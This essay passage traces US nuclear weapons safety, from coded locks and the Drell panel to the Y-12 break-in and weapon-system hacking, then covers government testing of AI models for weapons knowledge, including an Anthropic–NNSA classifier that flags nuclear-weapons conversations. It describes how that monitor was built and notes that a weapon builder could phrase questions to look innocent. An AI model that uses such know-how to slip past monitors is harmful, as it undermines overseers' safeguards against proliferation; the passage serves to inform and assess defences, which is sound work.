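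The earliest nuclear weapons engineers cared most that their weapons would always work. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recounts that in the 1940s the United States had enough uranium and plutonium for only a few weapons, so each one had to work. Designers aimed for fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses and duplicated components to achieve this. In the early 1950s, when more material was becoming available, a joint military and civilian committee relaxed the target to one failure in 100.

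At first, it was fairly easy to ensure that nuclear weapons never detonated by accident or without authorization. Crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had custody of the material. In the mid-1950s designers began sealing the material inside the weapon, mainly to use it more efficiently. After that, an accidental nuclear explosion was possible, and safety meant making one unlikely.

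Military commanders would have to fight with the weapons, so they worried about duds and delays. Presidents worried about a war starting by mistake or without their order, although they also wanted a quick response. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of a warhead's non-nuclear parts, had to satisfy both. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety there for three decades, writes that the engineers treated the delivery dates approved by the president as absolute. But they also had more reason than most to worry about old weapons. They stayed in their jobs much longer than the officers and Pentagon appointees they dealt with, and could expect somebody to call them back if an old design developed a fault.

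### Coded locks

Around 1960 the United States was placing nuclear weapons with its allies' forces in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried so much about the weapons' security that they halted further shipments until plans for locks were under way. Kennedy also wondered whether the arrangements for controlling the weapons were legal. American officials wanted the locks to stop an ally from seizing a weapon and to prevent "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

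The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962) committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands or on its way there, whether for American or allied forces. The devices, which became known as permissive action links, worked like combination locks. Custodians would receive the combination only after someone with the authority to approve firing had done so.

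The locks created a new form of the always/never dilemma. A weapon that needs a message before it will work is harder for a rogue officer to use, but it is more likely to be useless if the enemy cuts the telephone lines. Some officials feared that communications in Europe were so vulnerable that an attack could destroy the weapons before anyone had authorised their use. Kennedy accepted that risk. He sent his order to everyone who had to act on it, including the secretaries of state and defense and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, and recognised in it that the commission would need extra money. Few people in an ordinary organisation can assign responsibility and resources together as a president can.

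Commanders may still have bypassed the locks. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman long-range missiles in the 1970s and later became a prominent critic of nuclear policy. In 2004 he wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles, had set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. By his account, the crews' checklist included making sure the dials showed only zeros, and this continued until 1977. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

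Outsiders cannot settle this without classified records. Blair had worked in the launch centres, while the Air Force had the records and a reputation to protect. If he was right, the cause was an override, as in the Challenger launch discussed earlier, because the commanders knew what the locks were for and preferred "always". In that case, a civilian official who counted the installed locks would not have known that they did nothing.

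### A number for "never"

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, reproduces them. In normal storage and operation, the chance that faulty components would set off a weapon was not to exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion was not to exceed one in a million per weapon per accident.

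The phrases "over the weapon's lifetime" and "in each accident" matter as much as the numbers. The United States then had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. If each just met the limit for normal conditions, the chance that any of them would ever explode by itself was about

$$30{,}000 \times 10^{-9} = 0.00003$$

or one in 33,000. A limit of one in a million per weapon per year might sound almost as strict, but it would allow a chance of about 0.03, or one in 33, every year across the same stockpile.

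Nobody could check such limits by experiment, because that would mean burning millions of bombs. The Drell panel wrote that meeting them required adequate data, careful fault trees that covered every threatening environment, and "a certain amount of good judgment". The limits covered only faults in components, not someone deliberately giving the weapon the signals it needed. Stevens writes that the risk of unauthorised use depends so much on who is trying that nobody can meaningfully express it as a probability. An analyst at the imagined chemical plant would have the same trouble estimating the risk from an intruder.

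Walske also set no limit for scattering plutonium, a radioactive metal that can cause cancer when people inhale it as dust. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. In both crashes the bombs' ordinary explosives went off and contaminated the surroundings with plutonium, though there was no nuclear explosion. In 1990 the United States still had no numerical standard for scattering plutonium.

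The great advantage of a fixed limit is that military users cannot bargain it away for range or explosive power. But Stevens holds as a principle that once two designs meet the limit, the safer one should earn no extra credit, and the choice between them should depend on matters such as cost, size and weight. This gives engineers little reason to do better than the limit. A limit for new designs also does not make weapons already in the stockpile safer unless somebody pays to modify them.

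### Eleven years to begin a repair

By 1972 Sandia had developed a set of safety features for the electrical systems of nuclear weapons. They were meant to keep a weapon inert unless it received distinctive signals that an accident was very unlikely to imitate, and to make a vital part fail early in a fire so that the weapon could not detonate. The Air Force received the first bomb with these features in 1977.

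Sandia also pressed for changes to older weapons. In 1974 its vice president Glenn Fowler sent a letter questioning the safety of bombs on aircraft kept ready for rapid take-off. Joint studies of the stockpile followed between 1975 and 1977, and Sandia began its own initiative to improve old weapons. Stevens was not a neutral source, since he led much of the work on the new safety features, but official reviewers agreed with him that progress was slow. A presidential task group led by William Clark reported in 1985 that the government had identified technical means of improving the stockpile's safety by 1973 but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984, a delay the group called "distressing".

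The Drell panel blamed the priorities of Cold War programmes, which aimed first for the most explosive power per pound and the longest range. Money for improving old weapons went to producing new ones, and officials left the old weapons as they were because they expected to replace them. The Pentagon's policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which let the people who set the requirements decide how much safety was possible. For example, an explosive much less likely to go off in a crash was available, but it was weaker for its weight, so a warhead that used it would be heavier or less powerful.

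Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) tells this history partly through Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who spent much of his career arguing for the repairs. It reconstructs the September 1980 accident at Damascus, Arkansas, where a technician dropped a socket in a Titan II missile silo and it pierced a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing an airman and throwing the warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. Schlosser gives the engineers credit for such escapes but thinks luck played a large part. He obtained a 1969 memo in which a Sandia engineer judged that a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion when a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961.

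In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan had already questioned official confidence by using the record of the American nuclear forces to compare two theories. One holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they make safety a priority, train constantly and duplicate their safeguards. The other, Charles Perrow's, holds that complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly will have accidents whatever their managers do. Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory.

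One of his cases took place on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. Alarms rang at other bases too, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the system wrongly, and it signalled fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

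Sagan also argued that backups can create new dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule was monitoring an early-warning radar station in case an attack cut the station's communications. If its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, they might have destroyed the station, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

No American weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and the Drell panel found no accident that had scattered plutonium since the Air Force stopped flying bombers on airborne alert in 1968. Ending those flights was an operational decision that needed no new hardware. Near misses are open to interpretation, because the same event can be evidence that one safeguard worked or that several others failed.

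### Surety and the Drell panel

The problem became public in the spring of 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that Energy Department officials had told senators about problems with several types of warhead that could cause the weapons to burst open and scatter radioactive debris. The officials said all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the heads of the three weapons laboratories undercut this. The government took one type of missile off bombers on alert and modified some nuclear artillery shells. Congress then asked the Drell panel to investigate.

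By then officials used the word "surety" for safety, security and control of use together. The Drell panel defined each separately and noted that a measure taken to improve any one affects the other two.

| Part of surety | What it is meant to prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unintended nuclear explosions or releases of radioactive material | Parts that leave the weapon inert in a fire |
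| Security | Physical access without permission | Fences, guards and alarms |
| Control | Use without permission | Coded locks |

Stevens traces the grouping to an essay that he and a colleague from the Livermore weapons laboratory wrote in 1975, and the word "surety" to an army colonel. The term became official in 1984, when the Energy Department replaced "safety" with "surety" in the title of its annual report to the president on nuclear weapons. In 1991 Sandia set up a surety centre that also covered reliability, so one director was responsible both for making sure weapons worked when authorised and for preventing them from detonating otherwise.

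The common name achieved little by itself. In 1988, four years after the name changed, a review led by Gordon Moe found that "attention to safety has waned" and that the chance of an accident would remain unacceptably high until the government dealt with known problems. The Energy Department's most senior weapons post was vacant or filled only temporarily for more than three years before October 1990. During that time the department, which was supposed to argue for safety, had little influence against the Pentagon.

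The Drell panel also found that one department could dominate a joint committee. The Defense and Energy departments had two groups that considered the safety of each weapon. In both, the armed service that would use the weapon always supplied the chairman, and most members usually reported to that service. An officer who pressed a safety objection might damage his own career. The Nuclear Weapons Council, created in the 1980s to settle disputes between the two departments, had two members from Defense and one from Energy.

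The panel therefore wanted red teams from both departments to challenge every weapon's design and handling. Nobody who had worked on a weapon could join its red team, and a team that could not resolve a disagreement with the designers could take it to the council and, if necessary, to the two secretaries. The Energy Department would chair the council when it discussed safety. The panel also wanted those who thought a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers had instead asked their engineers to prove that launching was unsafe.

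These recommendations deal with authority more than communication. The laboratories had understood the dangers since the early 1970s and had described them in letters, studies and briefings, so most of the delay came from officials overriding their warnings. There may also have been a silo between senior officials and the secretaries, since the panel felt it had to insist that any safety concern reach the secretaries before they approved a weapon.

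Better organisation was only one reason the stockpile became safer. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written in 1995 by campaigners with no reason to flatter the laboratories, judged that the government had mostly resolved the Drell panel's concerns, largely by retiring weapons. Commanders had less need of the old designs after the Cold War. Where they still wanted a weapon, performance could still take priority over safety. The Drell panel had questioned the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile, whose designers had passed over the safer explosive in 1983, and suggested using a pause in production to consider a redesign, but the navy kept the original.

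Stevens lists three conditions for a good assessment of surety. Managers at every level must be committed to it, the assessors must have some independence, and they must know the relevant science and technology thoroughly, not just the methods of assessment. He considers commitment the most important. The last two conditions are hard to combine, because a weapon's designers usually know it best. The Drell panel's answer was to have each of the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives lead the review of the other's work.

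### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It had a reputation as one of the country's most secure sites and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three peace activists cut through three fences and reached, but did not enter, the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. According to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by POGO, a group that monitors government waste and misconduct, one of the activists was an 82-year-old nun, and they sang and chanted until a single guard arrived about 20 minutes later.

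The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how guards responded when activists broke in. The alarms went off as they should have. One officer looked for the cause with a movable camera, against the rules, and missed the intruders, who appeared on the screen. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning. The guard who finally drove over did not notice the activists until they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

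Conditions at the site make these errors easier to understand. Oak Ridge Today reported that lawmakers heard at congressional hearings that animals had caused so many false alarms that the guards might have become "numbed". A fixed camera covering where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. Guards often did not learn which equipment was broken until they tried to use it.

The contracts were part of the problem. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department in charge of nuclear weapons, had hired one company to run the site, including its cameras and sensors, and another to supply the guards. Only the guards' employer relied on this equipment in an emergency, and it could not make repairs. When the site began an $85 million security upgrade, the guards' employer raised many concerns, but the other company's project manager deferred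 many of them. Staff who should have been repairing old equipment were busy installing new equipment.

There had been a clear warning of this division in 2006, when the inspector general reported that the gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers at Y-12 were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guards' employer could have corrected the measurements before construction but had not passed the information on. In this case, the site only had to alter the barriers.

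Information about the broken cameras, by contrast, had reached the right people. Managers at the company that ran the site and federal officials both received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out what the faults together meant for the site's protection. Under a new system that gave contractors more freedom, federal officials believed they could no longer order repairs as long as the company had some substitute, such as sending a guard to look. One official said they had been told not to evaluate how the contractors worked. In the terms used earlier for unmanaged risk, the federal officials had the knowledge but thought they had neither the responsibility nor the means.

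Their supervisors in Washington, meanwhile, were receiving favorable quarterly reports that relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and senior officials considered Y-12 one of their best sites. A May 2012 review found that the site would very probably detect intruders, but it examined only the alarm system. That finding may have been correct, since the alarms did detect the activists.

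Some of the delay arose because Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant", which allowed repairs to wait, while the Pantex weapons plant in Texas rated its own "critical". Within 24 hours of the break-in, Y-12 had changed its rating and begun repairs. NNSA also put the guards under the company that ran the site, which removed the division between contracts. The equipment remained unreliable, and one repaired camera failed again within days.

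Integration at Y-12 took longer than changing a contract. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) states that the office had recommended in 2004 a comprehensive framework for the department's personnel security and access control systems. The Project On Government Oversight concluded from a later inspector general's report on Y-12's security overhaul that physical protection still seemed to be an afterthought.

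### Computers inside weapons

The Drell panel's definition of security concerned physical access. By the time of the Y-12 break-in, most modern weapons depended on software, so an attacker might not have needed to cross a fence. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that between 2012 and 2017, military testers found weaknesses that could defeat a weapon's mission in nearly all the major systems under development that they tested.

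The attacks were fairly simple. Two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team watched the operators' screens in real time, and a third made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several systems used the default passwords of commercial software, which testers looked up online. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although a testing official told GAO that such times mean little because a determined enemy could spend months trying.

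Operators often failed to notice the testers' intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately conspicuous. When testers repeatedly rebooted one system, its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed. On another, the intrusion detector correctly raised the alarm, but people had stopped paying attention because its warning light was always red. The guards at Y-12 had similarly become used to false alarms.

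Many officials in charge of these weapons told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. As evidence, they listed the protective measures they had installed. Officials whose systems had failed a test sometimes called it unrealistic, because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Testers and NSA officials replied that this extra help made up for real enemies having more time and money. The testers have the better argument, since one team had only 41 hours with a system and most tests left out industrial control systems, such as those that run a ship's engines.

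Auditors and scientific panels began warning about software in weapons in the early 1990s, but until about 2014 the Pentagon concentrated on protecting its office networks. Testers recalled that many people in the department did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons. Requirements for new weapons generally did not mention cybersecurity, so programme managers tried to avoid being tested on it.

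Safety practice also makes weapons harder to secure. Officials on one programme were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but checking that a fix would not disrupt the weapon could take months. An error that would be a nuisance in an email system could bring down an aircraft. Testers had to stop one assessment for safety reasons after scanning the system, a basic step that most attackers would take. Deciding whether to install a fix means weighing a known weakness against a possible malfunction, which requires understanding both the weapon and the attack. GAO heard that few people know cybersecurity, a particular weapon and the Pentagon's buying process, and that those who do tend to leave for better-paid private work.

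Secrecy stops the people who do have this knowledge from sharing it. The Pentagon usually classifies weaknesses in weapons already in service as top secret or higher. Staff on one heavily connected weapon told GAO they could not learn about weaknesses in the systems it connected to. Officials who assessed weapons across the department were not allowed to tell one programme what they had found in another, and some people who defended the systems lacked clearance to read about the threats. Some experts said designers had repeated old flaws in new weapons because nobody had told them about the earlier ones.

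The Pentagon maintains this silo on purpose and for good reason, since a shared list of every weapon's weaknesses would be a valuable target for spies. It is harder to say how much damage the secrecy does. In the clearest failures GAO describes, the information had already reached the programmes that needed it. One team broke into a system through weaknesses that an earlier test had reported, and found that the programme had corrected only one of 20. Programme officials said they had a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed a contractor's error.

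GAO's evidence has limits. GAO interviewed officials from nine programmes that it chose itself, and the Pentagon may have corrected some weaknesses before the weapons entered service. GAO did not name the systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them carry nuclear weapons.

### After 2018

The Pentagon had already begun to change its rules when GAO reported. From 2014 it issued or revised at least 15 policies on the cybersecurity of weapon systems, and Congress ordered it to assess each system's cyber weaknesses by the end of 2019. A GAO report in 2021 found that the new policies had not always reached the manufacturers. Some contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when awarded, and contractors generally build only what their contracts require.

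The Pentagon has protected ordinary computer systems for much longer, but they also had gaps. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) reviewed 24 business programmes and found that two had no strategy for reducing cybersecurity threats. Four had no plan to adopt "zero trust", an approach that makes every user and device prove its identity repeatedly instead of trusting anything already inside the network. The Pentagon's deadline for adopting it is 2027.

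GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes, now tracks how many complete key cybersecurity assessments before the decisions those assessments should inform. This is an improvement, because programme managers could once argue that cybersecurity did not apply to them. But the same report finds that major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, so a weapon begun in 2013, before the Pentagon changed its rules, could be reaching troops only now.

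Independent testing has meanwhile become weaker. Military testers found the weaknesses that GAO described in 2018 by repeatedly breaking into weapons whose managers thought them secure. A Pentagon office separate from the programmes oversaw this testing. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the number of programmes under the office's supervision fell sharply within a year. Some had finished testing or been cancelled, but the office had decided that others no longer needed its oversight. After staff cuts, the remaining officers told GAO that they were responsible for more weapons, often outside their own fields. GAO concluded that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, although it did not identify any case of this.

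## AI models, weapons knowledge and military use

Pentagon officials took decades to accept that hackers could break into weapons that run on software. AI companies have likewise had to accept that a program meant to answer questions may contain useful information about weapons. Before releasing a model, a company has to judge whether the model would help somebody build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The company's staff know how they trained the model and how to get the best answers out of it, but few know what a weapon builder would most need to learn. Weapons specialists do know, but they don't build the models and usually cannot see what users ask.

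### Marking the answers

Testing a model for dangerous knowledge involves asking it questions and having an expert compare its answers with the correct ones. For nuclear weapons, many of the correct answers are classified. American law also makes new nuclear weapon designs secret automatically, so a model could in principle produce a secret by combining public facts. An employee without a security clearance would have no way of knowing that it had done so.

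Having a cleared expert check a model's answers helps only partly. If a government physicist reads ten answers and tells the company that the third and seventh are right, the physicist has confirmed two secrets to people who may not be allowed to have them. A vaguer verdict, such as that the model did better than expected, reveals less but gives the engineers almost no guidance on what to fix.

AI companies promise their users privacy, so a weapons laboratory that wants to know whether anyone is asking a chatbot for help with a bomb cannot simply read the conversations.

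In biology the barrier is different, because most of what a model could teach about dangerous germs comes from published research and laboratory experience rather than classified files. People who write biology tests for AI models often choose to keep the questions private, because a good list would show which problems are worth solving and because a company could spoil the test by training its model on them.

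### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring together government specialists. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming. Their remit included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities, so it covered the subjects of all three expert communities.

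In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The taskforce continued and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

TRAINS deals with part of the marking problem, because its members can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge without sending that knowledge to a company. It still depends on companies to provide the models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving American and British government testers access to the company's systems at several stages of development, and calls the work voluntary. Outsiders cannot read tests that rely on classified knowledge, so they have little basis for judging whether the taskforce finds more than its member agencies would find separately.

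### A nuclear classifier

The most detailed public account of an AI developer working with a weapons agency concerns Anthropic and NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts began trying to get sensitive nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment.

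After a year of this testing, the two organisations built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless. Anthropic explains that NNSA first listed signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. They generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the results back. NNSA checked each label, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. NNSA did not have to share its classified knowledge, and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations. The company wrote that bridging the gap with the agency was harder than the engineering.

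In preliminary tests on artificial prompts, which Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It was right about 96.2% of all the prompts together. These figures reveal roughly what the test contained. If a share $h$ of the prompts was harmful, and the only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed, then

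$$1 - 0.052h = 0.962, \quad \text{so} \quad h \approx 0.73$$

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 80.

That uncertainty matters because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics is harmless. Even a 1% false alarm rate could bury the few dangerous conversations among many more harmless ones, as with the intelligence reports of 2001.

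Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately suspicious, and a careful weapon builder would try to make their questions sound like a student's.

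NNSA, which has the classified knowledge, checked artificial conversations, while Anthropic's staff judged the real ones. The staff might still not notice if an innocent-looking question contained a detail whose importance was classified.

### Biological and chemical tests

AI companies and governments rely partly on outside specialists for expertise in biology. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND among CAISI's partners. CAISI's agreements with such groups give it access to private tests. SecureBio helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. In 2025 the test's developers reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. They shared the questions with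 AI companies but did not publish them.

Even if a model answers questions better than an expert, a beginner using it may not be able to do what an expert can, because laboratory work also takes skill, equipment and time. Researchers can more directly measure how much a model helps by running an uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the internet alone and another with the internet and the model. OpenAI ran such a trial with 100 people in early 2024, using written tasks, and found a slight improvement that could have been due to chance.

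Such trials are usually too small to be reassuring. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, the model has made success half as likely again. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the researchers would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15 - 0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

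people in each group. "No significant improvement" in a trial of 100 people is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that developers and government testing institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern. Chemistry tests are newer. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of the company's partnership with the government centre CAISSI, formerly CAISI.

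### Tests that the public cannot see

Classification has spread from nuclear tests to cybersecurity, a field that used to publish a good deal. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told a few national security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. Developers who take part give the government access to any model above a classified threshold for up to 30 days before they offer it to "trusted partners".

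Officials have good reasons for secrecy here, since a public test would show attackers which models to use and let companies train for it. But in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. She proposes that government-funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but their independence would be limited because they already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check. The Drell panel's plan for the weapons laboratories to review each other was a similar compromise.

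According to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about these reports (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not release it. DualChem does not contradict this, since publishing a test is different from publishing particular models' results.

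| Arrangement | Who sees what | What the public sees | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS | Cleared staff of the member agencies see classified knowledge and the models | Its members and aims | Growing; more than ten agencies in May |
| Nuclear classifier | NNSA sees the secrets; Anthropic sees its users' conversations | The method, and accuracy on artificial prompts | Uncertain since NNSA ordered Anthropic to stop work in March |
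| Biosecurity evaluators | Evaluators see the questions and the model's answers; companies usually see the scores | Some scores, few questions | In use by companies and governments |
| Classified cyber tests | The NSA and a few other agencies | The executive order | Framework complete but unpublished when CBS News reported on it |

### Rules that leave out the armed forces

These arrangements are mainly about keeping weapons knowledge from criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Governments have been much less willing to let outsiders examine how their own forces use AI. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's stated reasons are that EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law already governs war. A defence ministry can therefore build a targeting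 aid from a commercial model without meeting the Act's requirements, while a hospital that uses the same model to triage patients must meet them.

The AI safety summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 concentrated on misuse of advanced general-purpose models and loss of control over them. Governments discussed military AI at separate meetings, which the Netherlands had started in The Hague that February. The TRAINS taskforce covers conventional military capabilities, but NIST says its purpose is to maintain American leadership and prevent adversaries from misusing American technology. NIST does not ask it to judge how the Pentagon uses AI.

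AI safety researchers have also given military AI little attention. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke reviewed research on global catastrophes and found that it had engaged with military AI only to a limited extent. They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, because existing weapons of mass destruction could cause the same harm more cheaply. They were more worried about AI in and around the systems that control nuclear weapons.

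This probably explains part of the neglect. Researchers who rank dangers by whether they threaten a large part of humanity have little reason to study a drone that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher. They leave it to lawyers and arms control specialists, who may never have tested a language model. But by the same ranking, they ought to care about nuclear command, which Maas and colleagues considered the greater danger. Its neglect is more likely due to secrecy, since outsiders cannot examine the software.

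In a 2024 paper on commercial models and military targeting, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the focus on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of how militaries were already using AI to gather intelligence, conduct surveillance and select targets. Commercial models learn from huge amounts of personal data, so an enemy who obtains one may also gain a tool for finding people. A military that builds on a commercial model also inherits its weaknesses, such as training data that someone could have corrupted. The three researchers suggested that armed forces might have to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models and personal data.

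Their point about inherited weaknesses is persuasive, particularly since Pentagon testers found weapon systems still using the default passwords of commercial software. But the strongest models come from companies, so under their remedy an army that trained its own model on less data would probably get a worse one, whose mistakes could also kill people. The criticism of AI safety also looks less fair in 2026 than it did in 2024, because military targeting has since become the subject of the best-known dispute between an AI safety company and a government.

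### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not change or switch off a model after delivering it.

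For some time the department did not regard the limits as a security problem. After 18 months of checks it cleared Anthropic for top secret work, and in July 2025 gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the department was pressing four AI companies to accept the same terms. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

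On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. In effect, he was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do business with the company.

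Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official whose memorandum justified it had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. The request was still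 pending on 20 November.

The dispute also affected the people who had built the nuclear classifier. After Trump's order, NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Judge Lin blocked the president's order on 26 March, but it is unclear whether the joint work resumed. The classifier itself may still work as before, because Anthropic runs it. But NNSA's experts are the ones who can tell whether its list of warning signs is out of date. The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons may therefore have weakened a defence against nuclear proliferation that both sides wanted.

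Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, emailed about the two limits for three months. Each seems to have understood what the other wanted, but they disagreed about who should decide. The quarrel was therefore not a silo in the sense used earlier for the CIA and FBI.

### The department's reply

Defence officials argue that the armed forces already have safeguards. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most weapons that would choose and attack targets without further human action, first before development and again before troops receive them. Military lawyers also review new weapons under the law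 of war.

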